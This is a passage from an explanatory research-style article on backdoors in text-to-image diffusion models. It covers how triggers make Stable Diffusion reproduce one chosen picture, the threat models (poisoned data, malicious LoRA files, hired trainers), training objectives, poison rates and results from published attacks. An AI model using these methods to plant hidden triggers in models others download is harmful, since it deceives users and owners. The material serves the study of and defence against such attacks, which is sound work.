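# Visual-target backdoors: text triggers that make an image generator produce one chosen picture

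## How text-to-image models work and what a backdoor in one is

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes the model produce something chosen by whoever planted it whenever the prompt contains a secret word, phrase or character. Otherwise, the model works as before. In a visual-target backdoor, the chosen output is a particular picture, such as a specific photograph or a logo in the corner of the generated image. Both attackers and model owners can use these backdoors. An owner can plant a picture that only they know how to call up, then use it later to show that a copy held by someone else came from their model.

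Most of the research concerns Stable Diffusion, a family of models whose weights (the learned numbers that determine a network's behaviour) anyone can download and alter. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the underlying design, whose three parts are a text encoder, a denoiser and an autoencoder.

### One prompt's way through Stable Diffusion

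The text encoder (in early versions, a network called CLIP) splits a prompt such as "a dog on a bench" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into a list of vectors called the text embedding. The program then fills a small grid with random numbers, which are pure noise. This grid is the starting latent. A latent is an image in compressed form. At a compression factor of 8, a picture 512 pixels square becomes a grid 64 cells square. The denoiser takes in the latent, the current step number and the text embedding, and predicts which part of the latent is noise. The program removes some of that noise and runs the denoiser again on the result, perhaps fifty times in all. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *When LoRA Betrays* that the early steps mostly settle the overall structure and the later ones the detail. Finally, the decoder, one half of the autoencoder, turns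 the finished latent into pixels in a single pass.

The starting noise differs from run to run, so the same prompt produces a different dog on a different bench each time. Anyone who wants the model to produce one exact picture has to overcome this variation.

The denoiser learns its job from captioned pictures. For a picture $x$ with caption $y$, the encoder, the autoencoder's other half, computes the latent $z$, and the text encoder computes the text embedding $c$. The training program then picks a step $t$ at random, draws noise $\epsilon$ from a normal distribution, and mixes the two:

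$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ is a preset number that shrinks from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows, so that $z_t$ runs from an almost clean latent to almost pure noise. The denoiser, $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, has to recover the noise from the mixture. Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, write the training loss as

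$$\mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon \rVert_2^2\right]$$

This is the squared error of the noise prediction, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures, captions, noise draws and steps. The text encoder and the autoencoder are trained beforehand and stay fixed during this training.

The training loss doesn't measure whether a caption is true. If the training set repeatedly pairs a nonsense word with one photograph, the model lowers its loss by learning that pairing. An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor through ordinary training on unusual pairs, without adding new components to the model.

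Text steers the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. Each of them computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \qquad K = W_K\,c, \qquad V = W_V\,c$$

The term $\varphi(z_t)$ is the denoiser's intermediate representation of the noisy latent, with one vector for each position in the picture. The learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ give each position a query (in $Q$) and each token a key (in $K$) and a value (in $V$). Multiplying queries by keys gives a score for each pair of position and token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax turns the scores at each position into positive weights that add up to one. The output at that position is the weighted sum of the values. At positions where the dog is forming, the token "dog" tends to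 get a large weight, so its value vector contributes heavily to the output there.

Keys and values are learned projections of the text embedding, and in this design the prompt affects the image only through them. An attacker can therefore change what a word does by altering either the text encoder, which supplies $c$, or the denoiser, which contains $W_K$ and $W_V$. *PEPPER* (2025), a paper on defences, groups the known attacks by which of these two components they alter. Some attacks on the denoiser involve no training. For example, *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) describes EvilEdit, which computes new projection matrices directly.

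One more formula comes in when the model generates. During training the program now and then replaces the caption with an empty one, written $\varnothing$, so the denoiser also learns to work without a prompt. At generation time it makes two predictions at each step, with the prompt and without it, and the program combines them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

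The number $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s = 1$ the empty-prompt terms cancel and only the ordinary prediction remains. Above 1, the formula amplifies the difference the prompt makes. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022), which introduced the method, uses a weight $w$ instead, with $s = 1 + w$, and found that stronger guidance makes samples look better but vary less. A trigger is part of the prompt, so guidance amplifies its effect too, and the reduced variety doesn't hinder an attacker who wants the same picture every time.

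Newer models keep this general design but use larger components. According to *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), Stable Diffusion XL has two text encoders, Stable Diffusion 3 has three and HiDream-I1 has four, and recent denoisers are transformers (the kind of network behind language models) instead of the older U-Net. Backdoor research has been slow to adopt the newer designs. In September 2026, *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) still used Stable Diffusion v1.5 and XL for its main experiments, with the transformer-based v3.5 as an additional check. Published success rates mostly describe the older designs and may not hold for the newest models.

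### Trigger, target and the two goals

The trigger is the word, phrase or character that activates the backdoor, and the target is what the backdoor makes the model produce. A prompt is called triggered if it contains the trigger and clean otherwise. The trigger can be very hard to see. In an example from Chen and colleagues, replacing a Latin "o" in "A dog on the bench" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter makes the model draw a bird on the bench. That is a concept-level backdoor, because the target is any bird rather than a particular picture. In a visual-target backdoor, the person who plants it supplies the target as an image. In *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested one in which the phrase "latte coffee" makes the model produce a fixed picture of a cat.

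Whoever plants a backdoor has two goals: to hit the target when the trigger is present, and to keep the model normal when it is absent. Lin and colleagues call these specificity and utility and put both into a single objective. For a text trigger and a fixed target image $x^{*}$ it comes down to

$$\min_{\hat M}\;\; \alpha \sum \lVert \hat M(y^{+},\epsilon) - x^{*} \rVert^2 \;+\; \gamma \sum \lVert \hat M(y,\epsilon) - M(y,\epsilon) \rVert^2$$

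Here $M$ is the original model and $\hat M$ is the backdoored one. Both take a prompt and starting noise $\epsilon$ and return a picture. The prompt $y$ is clean, $y^{+}$ is the same prompt with the trigger added, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ weight the two goals. The first sum is small when triggered prompts produce the target image whatever the noise, and the second is small when clean prompts produce the pictures the original model would have produced.

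This states the aim more than the procedure. Generating a finished picture at every training step would be slow, so actual methods usually compare something faster to compute, such as noise predictions or text embeddings. The two-part structure recurs throughout the literature, and so does the conflict between its two terms. Both act on the same weights, so a change that serves one can damage the other.

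### Who could plant one

The simplest attacker is someone who redistributes a model, with full control of its weights and as much time as the job needs. In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) imagine an attacker who uploads a backdoored model to a site such as Hugging Face. A user downloads it, measures the quality of its pictures and keeps it if the scores are good enough. This check cannot catch the backdoor because none of the test inputs contains the trigger.

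The redistributed file need not be a whole model. People often adapt an existing model by fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on a small set of new pictures. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights and yields a file as large as the original. LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* for language models, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns becomes

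$$W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. A square matrix with a thousand rows holds a million numbers, while a rank-4 addition to it holds eight thousand. $B$ starts at zero, so the model starts out unchanged, and after training a user can keep the addition as a separate file or merge it into the weights. In the comparison by Lyu and colleagues, an ordinary LoRA for Stable Diffusion v1.5 has about 11 million parameters against the base model's 860 million.

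LoRA files are small and easy to share. Lyu and colleagues point out that a single popular LoRA on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, can be downloaded hundreds of thousands or even millions of times, and that such communities generally don't check LoRAs for backdoors. An attacker who uses a malicious LoRA also doesn't have to persuade anyone to switch to an unfamiliar base model. Users add the LoRA to a model they already trust, to get a style or object that it does provide.

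A hired trainer is in nearly as strong a position. Zhai and colleagues consider a customer who, because training is expensive, outsources it to a cloud platform or an outside firm. The trainer controls the training process, including the loss, but does not know which prompts the customer will use to test the model.

An attacker who only contributes training data has much less control, since the victim runs the training and the attacker cannot edit the loss or the weights. But opportunities to do this are common. Truong, Dang and Le (2024) note in their survey, *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, that large models are trained on data from many open sources, some of which may be poisoned. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (2024) presents such an attack, which aims to make the model reproduce copyrighted pictures without changing the victim's fine-tuning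 procedure.

Sometimes the attacker types the trigger into a prompt, for instance to get a forbidden image past a filter that checks only the words, or publishes it so that others can embarrass the company that runs the model. Otherwise, the trigger has to end up in an unsuspecting user's prompt. Chen and colleagues consider this realistic because people copy prompts from strangers and because tools that rewrite prompts can insert odd characters that remain in the final text. Lyu and colleagues use an everyday phrase, "cool car", that a user might type on their own. An owner who plants a picture as proof of ownership doesn't have this problem, because they know the trigger and can type it when needed.

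### The measures

For triggered prompts, the strictest measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the pixels of the output and those of the target image. Zero means a perfect copy. MSE suits a fixed picture, though a copy shifted only slightly to one side can score badly.

A copy-detection score tolerates more differences between images. It usually comes from SSCD, a network that Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*. They count two images as copies only if both come from the same two-dimensional source, so two photographs of one statue do not qualify. During training, each image is cropped, blurred, recoloured or overlaid with text, and the network learns to give all versions of it similar vectors. The score is the cosine similarity of two such vectors, with 1 for vectors that point the same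 way. Researchers often use 0.5 as the threshold for a copy. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) applied that threshold to pictures generated from real users' prompts and flagged about 1,200 of them, or 1.2%, as likely duplicates of training images, with some false alarms among pictures of simple texture. The threshold is a convention, not a legal standard. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* reports a score below it, 0.47, for an example from the Getty Images lawsuit against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion.

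The attack success rate is the share of outputs, generated from triggered prompts, that a test counts as hitting the target. The rate depends heavily on the test, which may be a classifier built for the purpose, a general image classifier or, more recently, a large multimodal model that answers questions about the picture. Lin and colleagues evaluated EvilEdit with a cat as the target and got 37.1% using an image classifier and 61.1% using GPT-4o. Success rates from different papers are therefore comparable only when the papers use comparable tests.

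The CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text, as the cosine similarity between the vectors that CLIP assigns to each. Researchers compare the output of a triggered prompt with a description of the target, and the output of a clean prompt with the prompt itself. A high score can indicate that a picture shows a cat, but it cannot establish that the picture is one particular photograph of a cat.

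Two further measures concern only the model's normal behaviour. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far a large set of generated images is from a set of real ones, and lower values mean better quality. It can't be used to judge a single image. LPIPS measures the perceptual difference between two images. Researchers give the original and backdoored models the same clean prompt and the same starting noise, then use LPIPS to compare the results. A low value means that the backdoor has hardly changed what an ordinary user would see.

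## What changes when the target is one picture instead of a concept

A backdoor's target can be narrow or broad. The narrowest is a single photograph that the model reproduces in full for every triggered prompt. A fixed logo in the corner of an otherwise normal image is nearly as narrow. Concept-level backdoors have broader targets, such as an object class like cats or a style like black-and-white photography. One particular dog, shown in new poses and places, falls in between because the attacker supplies a few photographs of it but doesn't need the model to copy any of them exactly.

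### Five types of target and one loss

In BackdoorDM, Lin and colleagues sort the targets of existing attacks into four types and propose a fifth, ObjectAdd:

| Type | What a triggered prompt produces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ImageFix | The same complete picture every time | A fixed picture of a cat |
| ImagePatch | A normal picture with a fixed pattern added | A small image in the top-left corner |
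| ObjectRep | The picture described, with one object replaced | A cat where the prompt has a dog |
| ObjectAdd | The picture described, with something extra | A zebra beside the dog, or three dogs |
| StyleAdd | The picture described, in a chosen style | A black-and-white photo |

The pattern in ImagePatch can also be as large as the image, in which case the attack fades it and lays it over the whole picture. The taxonomy has no separate type for a particular subject. Lin and colleagues classify attacks based on personalisation (teaching a model a new subject from a few photographs) as ObjectRep, and they used six images for each of these attacks.

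All five types fit a single objective, of which the two-part formula for a fixed image is a special case:

$$\min_{\hat M}\;\; \alpha L_{\text{text}} + \beta L_{\text{noise}} + \gamma L_{\text{utility}}$$

$$L_{\text{text}} = \sum \big\lVert \hat M(\tau_{tr}(y),\epsilon) - \pi_S\big(M(\tau_{tar}(y),\epsilon)\big) \big\rVert^2$$

As before, $M$ is the original model and $\hat M$ is the backdoored one. The function $\tau_{tr}$ puts the trigger into the prompt $y$, and $\tau_{tar}$ turns $y$ into a target prompt by adding, deleting or replacing words. The function $\pi_S$ changes a picture using a supplied set of images, $S$. The term $L_{\text{noise}}$ has the same form but covers triggers hidden in the starting noise, and $L_{\text{utility}}$ keeps the response to clean prompts normal.

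Suppose the prompt is "a dog on a bench". To replace dogs with cats, the attacker supplies no images, and $\pi_S$ leaves pictures unchanged. The target prompt is "a cat on a bench", and the target is the picture the original model generates for it from the same starting noise. For a fixed image, $\pi_S$ discards that picture and returns one from $S$, so the target prompt has no effect. For a patch, $\pi_S$ pastes the pattern onto the original model's picture of the dog.

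The target of a concept-level backdoor varies with the prompt and the noise, whereas a fixed target image stays the same regardless of either. When the target is a patch, only the pixels within the patch stay constant.

### Why every seed leads to the same picture

A program draws the starting noise from a random number generator initialised with a number called the seed. The training loss determines how the seed affects the finished picture.

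The noisy latent is $z_t = a z_0 + s\epsilon$, where $a = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and $s = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. Because the loss is a squared error, the denoiser's optimal prediction of $\epsilon$ is the average of all the noises that could have produced this $z_t$ under this prompt, each weighted by its probability. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) bases its analysis of copied training images on the same average.

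Suppose that training pairs the trigger with one picture only, whose latent is $z_0$. Then only one noise is possible, and the best guess is

$$\epsilon^{*} = \frac{z_t - a z_0}{s}$$

Each noise prediction implies an estimate of the finished latent, which comes from solving the mixing formula for $z_0$:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - s\,\epsilon^{*}}{a}$$

Substituting the first formula into the second gives $\hat z_0 = z_0$ for any $z_t$, so the estimate is correct at every step and for every seed. Generation moves the latent towards this estimate and ends on it. Every run therefore gives the decoder the same latent, which it turns into the same pixels.

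For a concept, many pictures $x_1, x_2, \dots$ go with the same words. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, give the exact optimum for a finite set of equally likely pictures. In terms of noise it is

$$\epsilon^{*} = \sum_n w_n\,\frac{z_t - a x_n}{s}, \qquad w_n \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z_t - a x_n\rVert^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

The weights $w_n$ add up to one and are larger for pictures that were more likely to lead to $z_t$. Because the weights depend on $z_t$, the estimate of the finished picture now does too.

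For example, suppose a "picture" is a single number, with $a = 0.6$, $s = 0.8$ and $z_t = 0.4$. If the only target is 2, the best noise prediction is $(0.4 - 1.2)/0.8 = -1$, and the implied picture is $(0.4 + 0.8)/0.6 = 2$. If the target is equally likely to be 2 or −2, the corresponding noises are −1 and 2. The smaller noise is more probable under a normal distribution, so the weights are about 0.82 and 0.18, and the best prediction is about −0.45. The implied picture is then about 1.27, a blend that matches neither target.

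Suppose the next step takes the latent to a noise level with $a = 0.8$ and $s = 0.6$. In the two-picture case, the latent becomes about 0.74 and the implied picture jumps to 1.99, which mostly determines which picture is generated. If the latent had started at −0.4, both values would have had the opposite sign, and generation would have headed for −2. With a single target, the implied picture is 2 even if the latent starts at −0.4.

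Between these cases lies the particular dog seen in a few photographs. If the possible pictures follow a normal distribution with variance $v$, a change in $z_t$ shifts the implied picture by that change times

$$\frac{a v}{a^2 v + s^2}$$

When $a = 0.6$ and $s = 0.8$, this factor rises from 0 for a single picture to 0.09 at $v = 0.1$ and 1.15 at $v = 4$, so the seed matters more as the target gets broader.

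### How far real networks follow the formula

The formulas describe an ideal denoiser, which is a poor description of a trained one for ordinary prompts. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, point out that the ideal denoiser always ends on one of its training pictures, while trained networks usually produce new ones. They also trained networks on two non-overlapping sets of pictures. Early in training, networks trained on different sets produced nearly identical images from the same starting noise, so the noise largely determined the picture.

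Hunt and colleagues explain the new pictures with a simplified model that estimates each pixel from limited information, such as the patch around it. The model copies a training picture when that information exceeds the logarithm of the number of training pictures, because the information is then enough to identify the picture the noisy image came from. With only one training picture, the logarithm is zero and no identification is needed, so the model copies that picture.

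Experiments by Gu and colleagues also support this. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels square, and counted an output as a copy if its distance from the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance from the second nearest. A network trained on all 50,000 pictures made no copies. With 1,000 pictures and ten times the usual training, more than 90% of the outputs were copies. When they assigned labels to the full set at random, the share of copies rose from 0% to more than 65%. This is probably because a label that goes with few pictures leaves the network few to average over, and a trigger paired with one picture leaves only that picture.

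A trained network still makes errors, and these count most at the start of generation. An error in the noise prediction becomes an error $s/a$ times as large in the implied picture. At $a = 0.1$ the factor is about ten. Kim and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. If the expected training loss for a prompt and its picture is at most $\ell$ at the noisiest step, then

$$\Pr\big(\lVert \hat z_0 - z_0\rVert \le r\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{s^2}{a^2}\,\frac{\ell}{r^2}$$

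for any tolerance $r$, up to a term that vanishes as $a$ approaches zero. A sufficiently low loss therefore makes the very first estimate close to the target. This concerns the prediction made with the prompt. Guidance mixes in the prediction made without it, which at that point is close to the average of all training pictures.

Stable Diffusion has also memorised some pictures by accident, and these show the effect in a full-sized model. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, examined 500 prompts for which version 1 reproduces training images, in whole or in part. With these prompts, the outputs converged on the memorised picture, seemingly regardless of the starting noise. Different ordinary prompts with the same starting noise, by contrast, often gave pictures with similar layouts and colours. The memorised prompts also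 changed the noise prediction more than ordinary ones did, usually from the first step.

### Consequences for the prompt, the target and the weights

When the target is a fixed whole image, the rest of the prompt stops mattering. If "a dog on a bench" and "a castle at night" must both produce the same picture once they contain the trigger, training pushes the denoiser to ignore everything else in the prompt. The BackdoorDM benchmark measures how much of the remaining prompt still appears in the picture, but leaves ImageFix out of that measurement because none of it is supposed to appear. Lin and colleagues used cross-attention to plot how strongly each word of a triggered prompt affects each part of the picture. In their example of a fixed-image backdoor, the plots for different words had become alike, while in an object-replacement backdoor they were still distinct.

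When an image generator has accidentally memorised a picture, whether it copies that picture also depends on a few words in the prompt. Wen and colleagues found that changing the two most influential words or symbols could stop the copying, while even extensive changes to less influential ones did not.

This makes a whole-image backdoor conspicuous to anyone who triggers it by mistake, since a request for a castle returns an unrelated photograph. That may suit an owner who wants to prove where a model came from. A patch avoids the problem because the prompt and the seed still shape the rest of the image. Only the patch's pixels are constant, so the single-target formula applies there, at least roughly, and the average over many possible pictures applies everywhere else.

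An image target also doesn't need a description. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen and colleagues distinguish attacks on the whole prompt, an object, a style and an action, and specify each target in words. The whole-prompt attack comes closest to producing a fixed image, because it replaces everything the user typed with one target prompt. But even a long prompt fits many pictures, and the seed determines which one the model generates. With an image target, an attacker can make the trigger produce a private photograph or an abstract pattern that no caption would specify exactly.

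The distinction between targeting a concept and targeting one picture is less clear when the model has already memorised the picture. Wen and colleagues mention that Midjourney, an image-generation service, banned prompts containing "Afghan" to avoid producing images close to a famous copyrighted photograph of an Afghan girl. If certain words already make a model produce nearly the same picture each time, a backdoor can produce it by redirecting the trigger to those words, without teaching the model a new picture.

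In every other case the model has to store detail that it did not have. A concept-level backdoor can rely on what the model knows. *Awakening the Hydra* describes the usual mechanism as a redirection, in which training reduces the distance

$$\lVert h(p^{\tau}) - h(c_t)\rVert_2^2$$

between the text embedding $h(p^{\tau})$ of the triggered prompt and the embedding $h(c_t)$ of the target concept. The denoiser already knows how to draw a cat, and the trigger only has to lead there. No such destination exists for a new photograph. Its latent in Stable Diffusion v1.5 holds 16,384 numbers, four for each cell of the grid, and the changed weights or the changed embedding must make the model reproduce them. The difference can show up in the cost: in BackdoorDM's tests the fixed-image attack on Stable Diffusion ran for about 29 hours and EvilEdit, which redirects a word, for 17 seconds.

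The generator probably has enough capacity to memorise one picture, and the harder part is keeping clean prompts unaffected. The networks of Gu and colleagues could memorise about 1,000 pictures at 32 × 32 pixels but about 8,000 at 8 × 8, because more detailed pictures use more capacity. A wider network could memorise about 5,000 at 32 × 32.

### Forerunners with triggers in the starting noise

The first backdoors of this kind in diffusion models used no text. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) and *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) hid the trigger in the starting noise of models that generate pictures without a prompt. In BackdoorDM's objective, $\alpha$ is zero for these attacks, and the model learns the backdoor through $L_{\text{noise}}$. *TERD* (2024), a paper on defences, notes that such attackers need access to the training process, and that the trigger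 and target are both arrays of the same shape as an image.

Chou and colleagues called their method BadDiffusion. For a share of the training examples, the poison rate, it replaces the usual mixture of picture and noise with

$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^{*} + \big(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\big)\,r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x^{*}$ is the target image and $r$ is an ordinary training picture with the trigger pattern stamped on it. The mixture goes from the target at the clean end to $r$ with heavy noise added at the noisy end. For these examples, the loss trains the denoiser to predict the noise plus a multiple of $r$, so it learns to remove the trigger as it brings out the target. A text trigger is simpler in this respect because the prompt is available at every step and the noise doesn't have to change.

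On CIFAR-10, Chou and colleagues trained a public model for 50 more passes through the data, and a poison rate of 5% was enough for most combinations of trigger and target. On a model that generates faces 256 pixels square, a poison rate of 20% was enough to make it produce a picture of a cat when a pair of glasses was added to the noise. With 50% poisoning on CIFAR-10, a simple box as the target reduced the quality of clean images more than a picture of a hat did, so the researchers suggested that complex targets may not be harder to plant. Those pictures were only 32 pixels square, and the result may not hold for a detailed photograph.

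TrojDiff shifts the starting noise in a slightly different way. Its triggered noise is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\delta + \gamma\,\epsilon$$

where $\delta$ is the trigger, for instance a Hello Kitty image, and $\gamma$ was 0.6 for that kind of trigger. As Truong and colleagues explain in their survey, TrojDiff computes a separate schedule for the trigger over the generation steps, while BadDiffusion reuses the one for the noise.

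TrojDiff is especially relevant here because it compared a single image with whole classes. One target was a picture of Mickey Mouse. Another was a class from the model's own training data: horses for CIFAR-10 and, for CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, smiling faces with heavy makeup and slightly open mouths. The third was a class from elsewhere, handwritten eights. All three attacks worked. Under the standard sampler (the procedure that carries out the generation steps), the average MSE for Mickey Mouse was 0.0000125 on CIFAR-10 and 0.000138 on CelebA. A classifier recognised 85% of the horses, compared with 90% of real test pictures of horses, and more than 99% of the eights. MSE and classifier results are not on a common scale, but the quality of clean images is. The table gives the FID for clean noise, averaged over two kinds of trigger, with DDPM as the standard sampler and DDIM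 as a faster one:

| Target | CIFAR-10, DDPM | CelebA, DDPM | CIFAR-10, DDIM | CelebA, DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same extra training) | 4.60 | 5.88 | 4.25 | 6.29 |
| Class from the training data | 4.72 | 5.65 | 4.37 | 6.08 |
| Class from elsewhere | 4.80 | 5.55 | 4.82 | 6.28 |
| Single image | 4.61 | 5.80 | 4.39 | 6.40 |

Chen and colleagues suggest, based on the first column, that a whole distribution is harder to learn than one image and takes up more of the model's capacity, but the other columns give this little support. On CelebA the single image has the highest FID of the three targets under both samplers, and on CIFAR-10 with DDIM it is level with the class from the training data. All differences between targets are below half a point. The experiment does show that, in a small model without text, either kind of target can leave clean images almost unharmed.

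BadDiffusion's altered noise makes its backdoor sensitive to the choice of sampler. In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou and colleagues tested its training loss with DDIM and three other fast samplers, and triggered noise no longer produced the target, with an MSE between 0.12 and 0.24. A loss that accounted for the sampler brought the MSE below 0.001, with slightly better FID in nearly every case. In the single-target derivation for a text trigger, the noise is ordinary and the implied picture is correct at every step, so the choice of sampler should matter much less. *VillanDiffusion* also included a text-trigger version that fine-tunes Stable Diffusion's denoiser.

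## Training the denoiser to recall the picture

The most direct way to plant a picture is to go on training the denoiser with it. The training program pairs the target image with a triggered prompt and applies the usual loss. If $z^{*}$ is the latent of the target image and $c^{+}$ is the text embedding of the triggered prompt, that loss is

$$L_{\text{target}} = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z^{*}_t, t, c^{+}) - \epsilon \rVert_2^2\right]$$

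where $z^{*}_t$ is $z^{*}$ mixed with noise to the level of step $t$. The lower this loss gets, the closer the model comes to the ideal single-picture case, in which triggered prompts lead to the target image from any seed. Published methods hardly differ in this part. They differ in how they protect the response to clean prompts.

### Training on the target image alone

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models*, tried the target loss without any protection. They wanted to mark Stable Diffusion v1.4 so that its owner could recognise it later, and they fine-tuned both the denoiser and the text encoder until the prompt "[V]", a string with no meaning of its own, produced a picture of their choice. They tested four pictures: a photograph of a puppet, the portrait known as Lena (long a standard test image in image processing), an image of some words and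 a QR code. They write the loss as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\eta_t\,\lVert x_\theta^t(\alpha_t\tilde x + \sigma_t\epsilon,\ \tilde c) - \tilde x \rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the target image, $\tilde c$ is the trigger prompt, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions of picture and noise. The denoiser $x_\theta^t$ predicts the clean picture instead of the noise. Since each prediction can be calculated from the other, this version differs from $L_{\text{target}}$ only in the weight given to each step, which $\eta_t$ controls.

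The model learned to produce the target image on request, but its other pictures deteriorated. Zhao and colleagues tracked its output during training for prompts such as "A dog and a cat playing on the playground". The pictures still showed roughly the right subject but lost their fine detail and realism. They did not turn into the target image, whereas in earlier work on GANs (an older kind of image generator), fine-tuning on a few pictures soon made the generator reproduce them whatever the input.

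A simplified case shows how the damage can arise. Treat each text embedding as a single vector, and suppose that the only trainable part is one projection matrix $W$. To produce the target image, the projection of $c^{+}$ has to shift by some vector $\delta$. The smallest change to $W$ that achieves this is

$$\Delta W = \frac{\delta\,(c^{+})^{T}}{\lVert c^{+}\rVert^2}$$

and it shifts the projection of any other embedding $c$ by

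$$\Delta W\,c = \delta\;\frac{(c^{+})^{T}c}{\lVert c^{+}\rVert^2}$$

If the two embeddings have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.5, the clean prompt gets half the shift meant for the trigger. Real training changes many layers at once, and the target loss does not favour the smallest change.

### Penalising changes to the weights

Zhao and colleagues' remedy was to add a penalty on the distance between the new weights $\theta$ and the original ones $\hat\theta$:

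$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\eta_t\,\lVert x_\theta^t(\alpha_t\tilde x + \sigma_t\epsilon,\ \tilde c) - \tilde x \rVert_2^2\right] + \lambda\,\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert_1$$

The last term adds up the absolute changes of all the weights and multiplies the sum by $\lambda$. This is an L1 penalty, which Zhao and colleagues chose because it favours sparse changes. It works like a fixed price per unit of change. At a minimum of the whole objective, a weight that has moved satisfies

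$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}\right| = \lambda$$

where $L$ is the first term, and a weight that has stayed put has a derivative no larger than $\lambda$. In other words, a weight moves only if moving it reduces the target loss by more than the price. A penalty on squared changes would charge almost nothing for very small ones, so nearly every weight would drift a little.

They tested several values of $\lambda$ with the QR code as the target. A QR code is a demanding target because a picture that merely looks like one is useless if a phone can't read it. With $\lambda = 0$, the trigger worked, but ordinary prompts gave badly degraded pictures. With a large $\lambda$, the ordinary pictures stayed good, but the trigger produced only a meaningless pattern resembling a QR code. At $\lambda = 10^{-3}$, the code scanned and the ordinary pictures were still high quality.

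The penalty needs no data beyond the one picture and its prompt, so it suits anyone who has the weights of a large model but not its training set. However, it measures the size of a change and not its effect, so it penalizes a small change to a sensitive weight no more than the same change to an unimportant one. The evidence for clean prompts is also fairly thin, consisting mainly of example pictures and some CLIP scores for selected prompts. Zhao and colleagues list the remaining loss of quality as a limitation.

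### Adding ordinary pictures to the training

In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou and colleagues protect normal behaviour by continuing ordinary training alongside the backdoor. In the notation used here, their loss for text triggers is

$$\eta_c\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon\rVert^2\right] + \eta_p\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z^{*}_t,t,c^{+})-\epsilon\rVert^2\right]$$

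The first term uses a real picture with its caption, and the second uses the target image with the same caption plus the trigger. Both are the standard training loss, weighted by $\eta_c$ and $\eta_p$. Chou and colleagues derive the formula by maximising the likelihood of both kinds of pair, which gives a bound with these two terms.

The trigger in *VillanDiffusion* has to work with any caption, whereas Zhao and colleagues' trigger is the entire prompt, so their model has to learn only one new pairing. The clean term in *VillanDiffusion* trains the model on what the same caption should produce without the trigger. Together, the two terms make the output depend on whether the trigger is present.

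Chou and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 with a rank-4 LoRA for 50,000 steps, one example at a time and with both weights set to 1. They kept the text encoder frozen, and say they were the first to show that a text trigger could work without changing it. They tried ten triggers on each of two datasets, one of captioned Pokémon pictures and one of celebrity faces. The Pokémon set has only 833 pictures, and they used 90% of them for training. The model therefore saw each training picture about 67 times on average, and the target image, here a cat, 50,000 times.

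For clean prompts, the backdoored model had a slightly better FID than the clean model on the face dataset but not on the Pokémon dataset. Chou and colleagues attributed the difference to the Pokémon dataset being smaller and less varied. The trigger's wording strongly affected how well it worked, because a frozen text encoder may give a caption almost the same embedding with and without the trigger.

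These FID scores cover a narrow range of prompts, since the captions came from the training dataset. They don't show whether a model trained on Pokémon still draws a good dog on a bench, and the clean term gives some reason to doubt it. The prediction that minimises this term is an average over the pictures in the fine-tuning dataset, not those the original model learned from. The term therefore pulls the model towards the new pictures wherever they conflict with its original behaviour. This doesn't matter to an attacker who offers it as a model for drawing Pokémon.

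### Using a frozen copy as the reference

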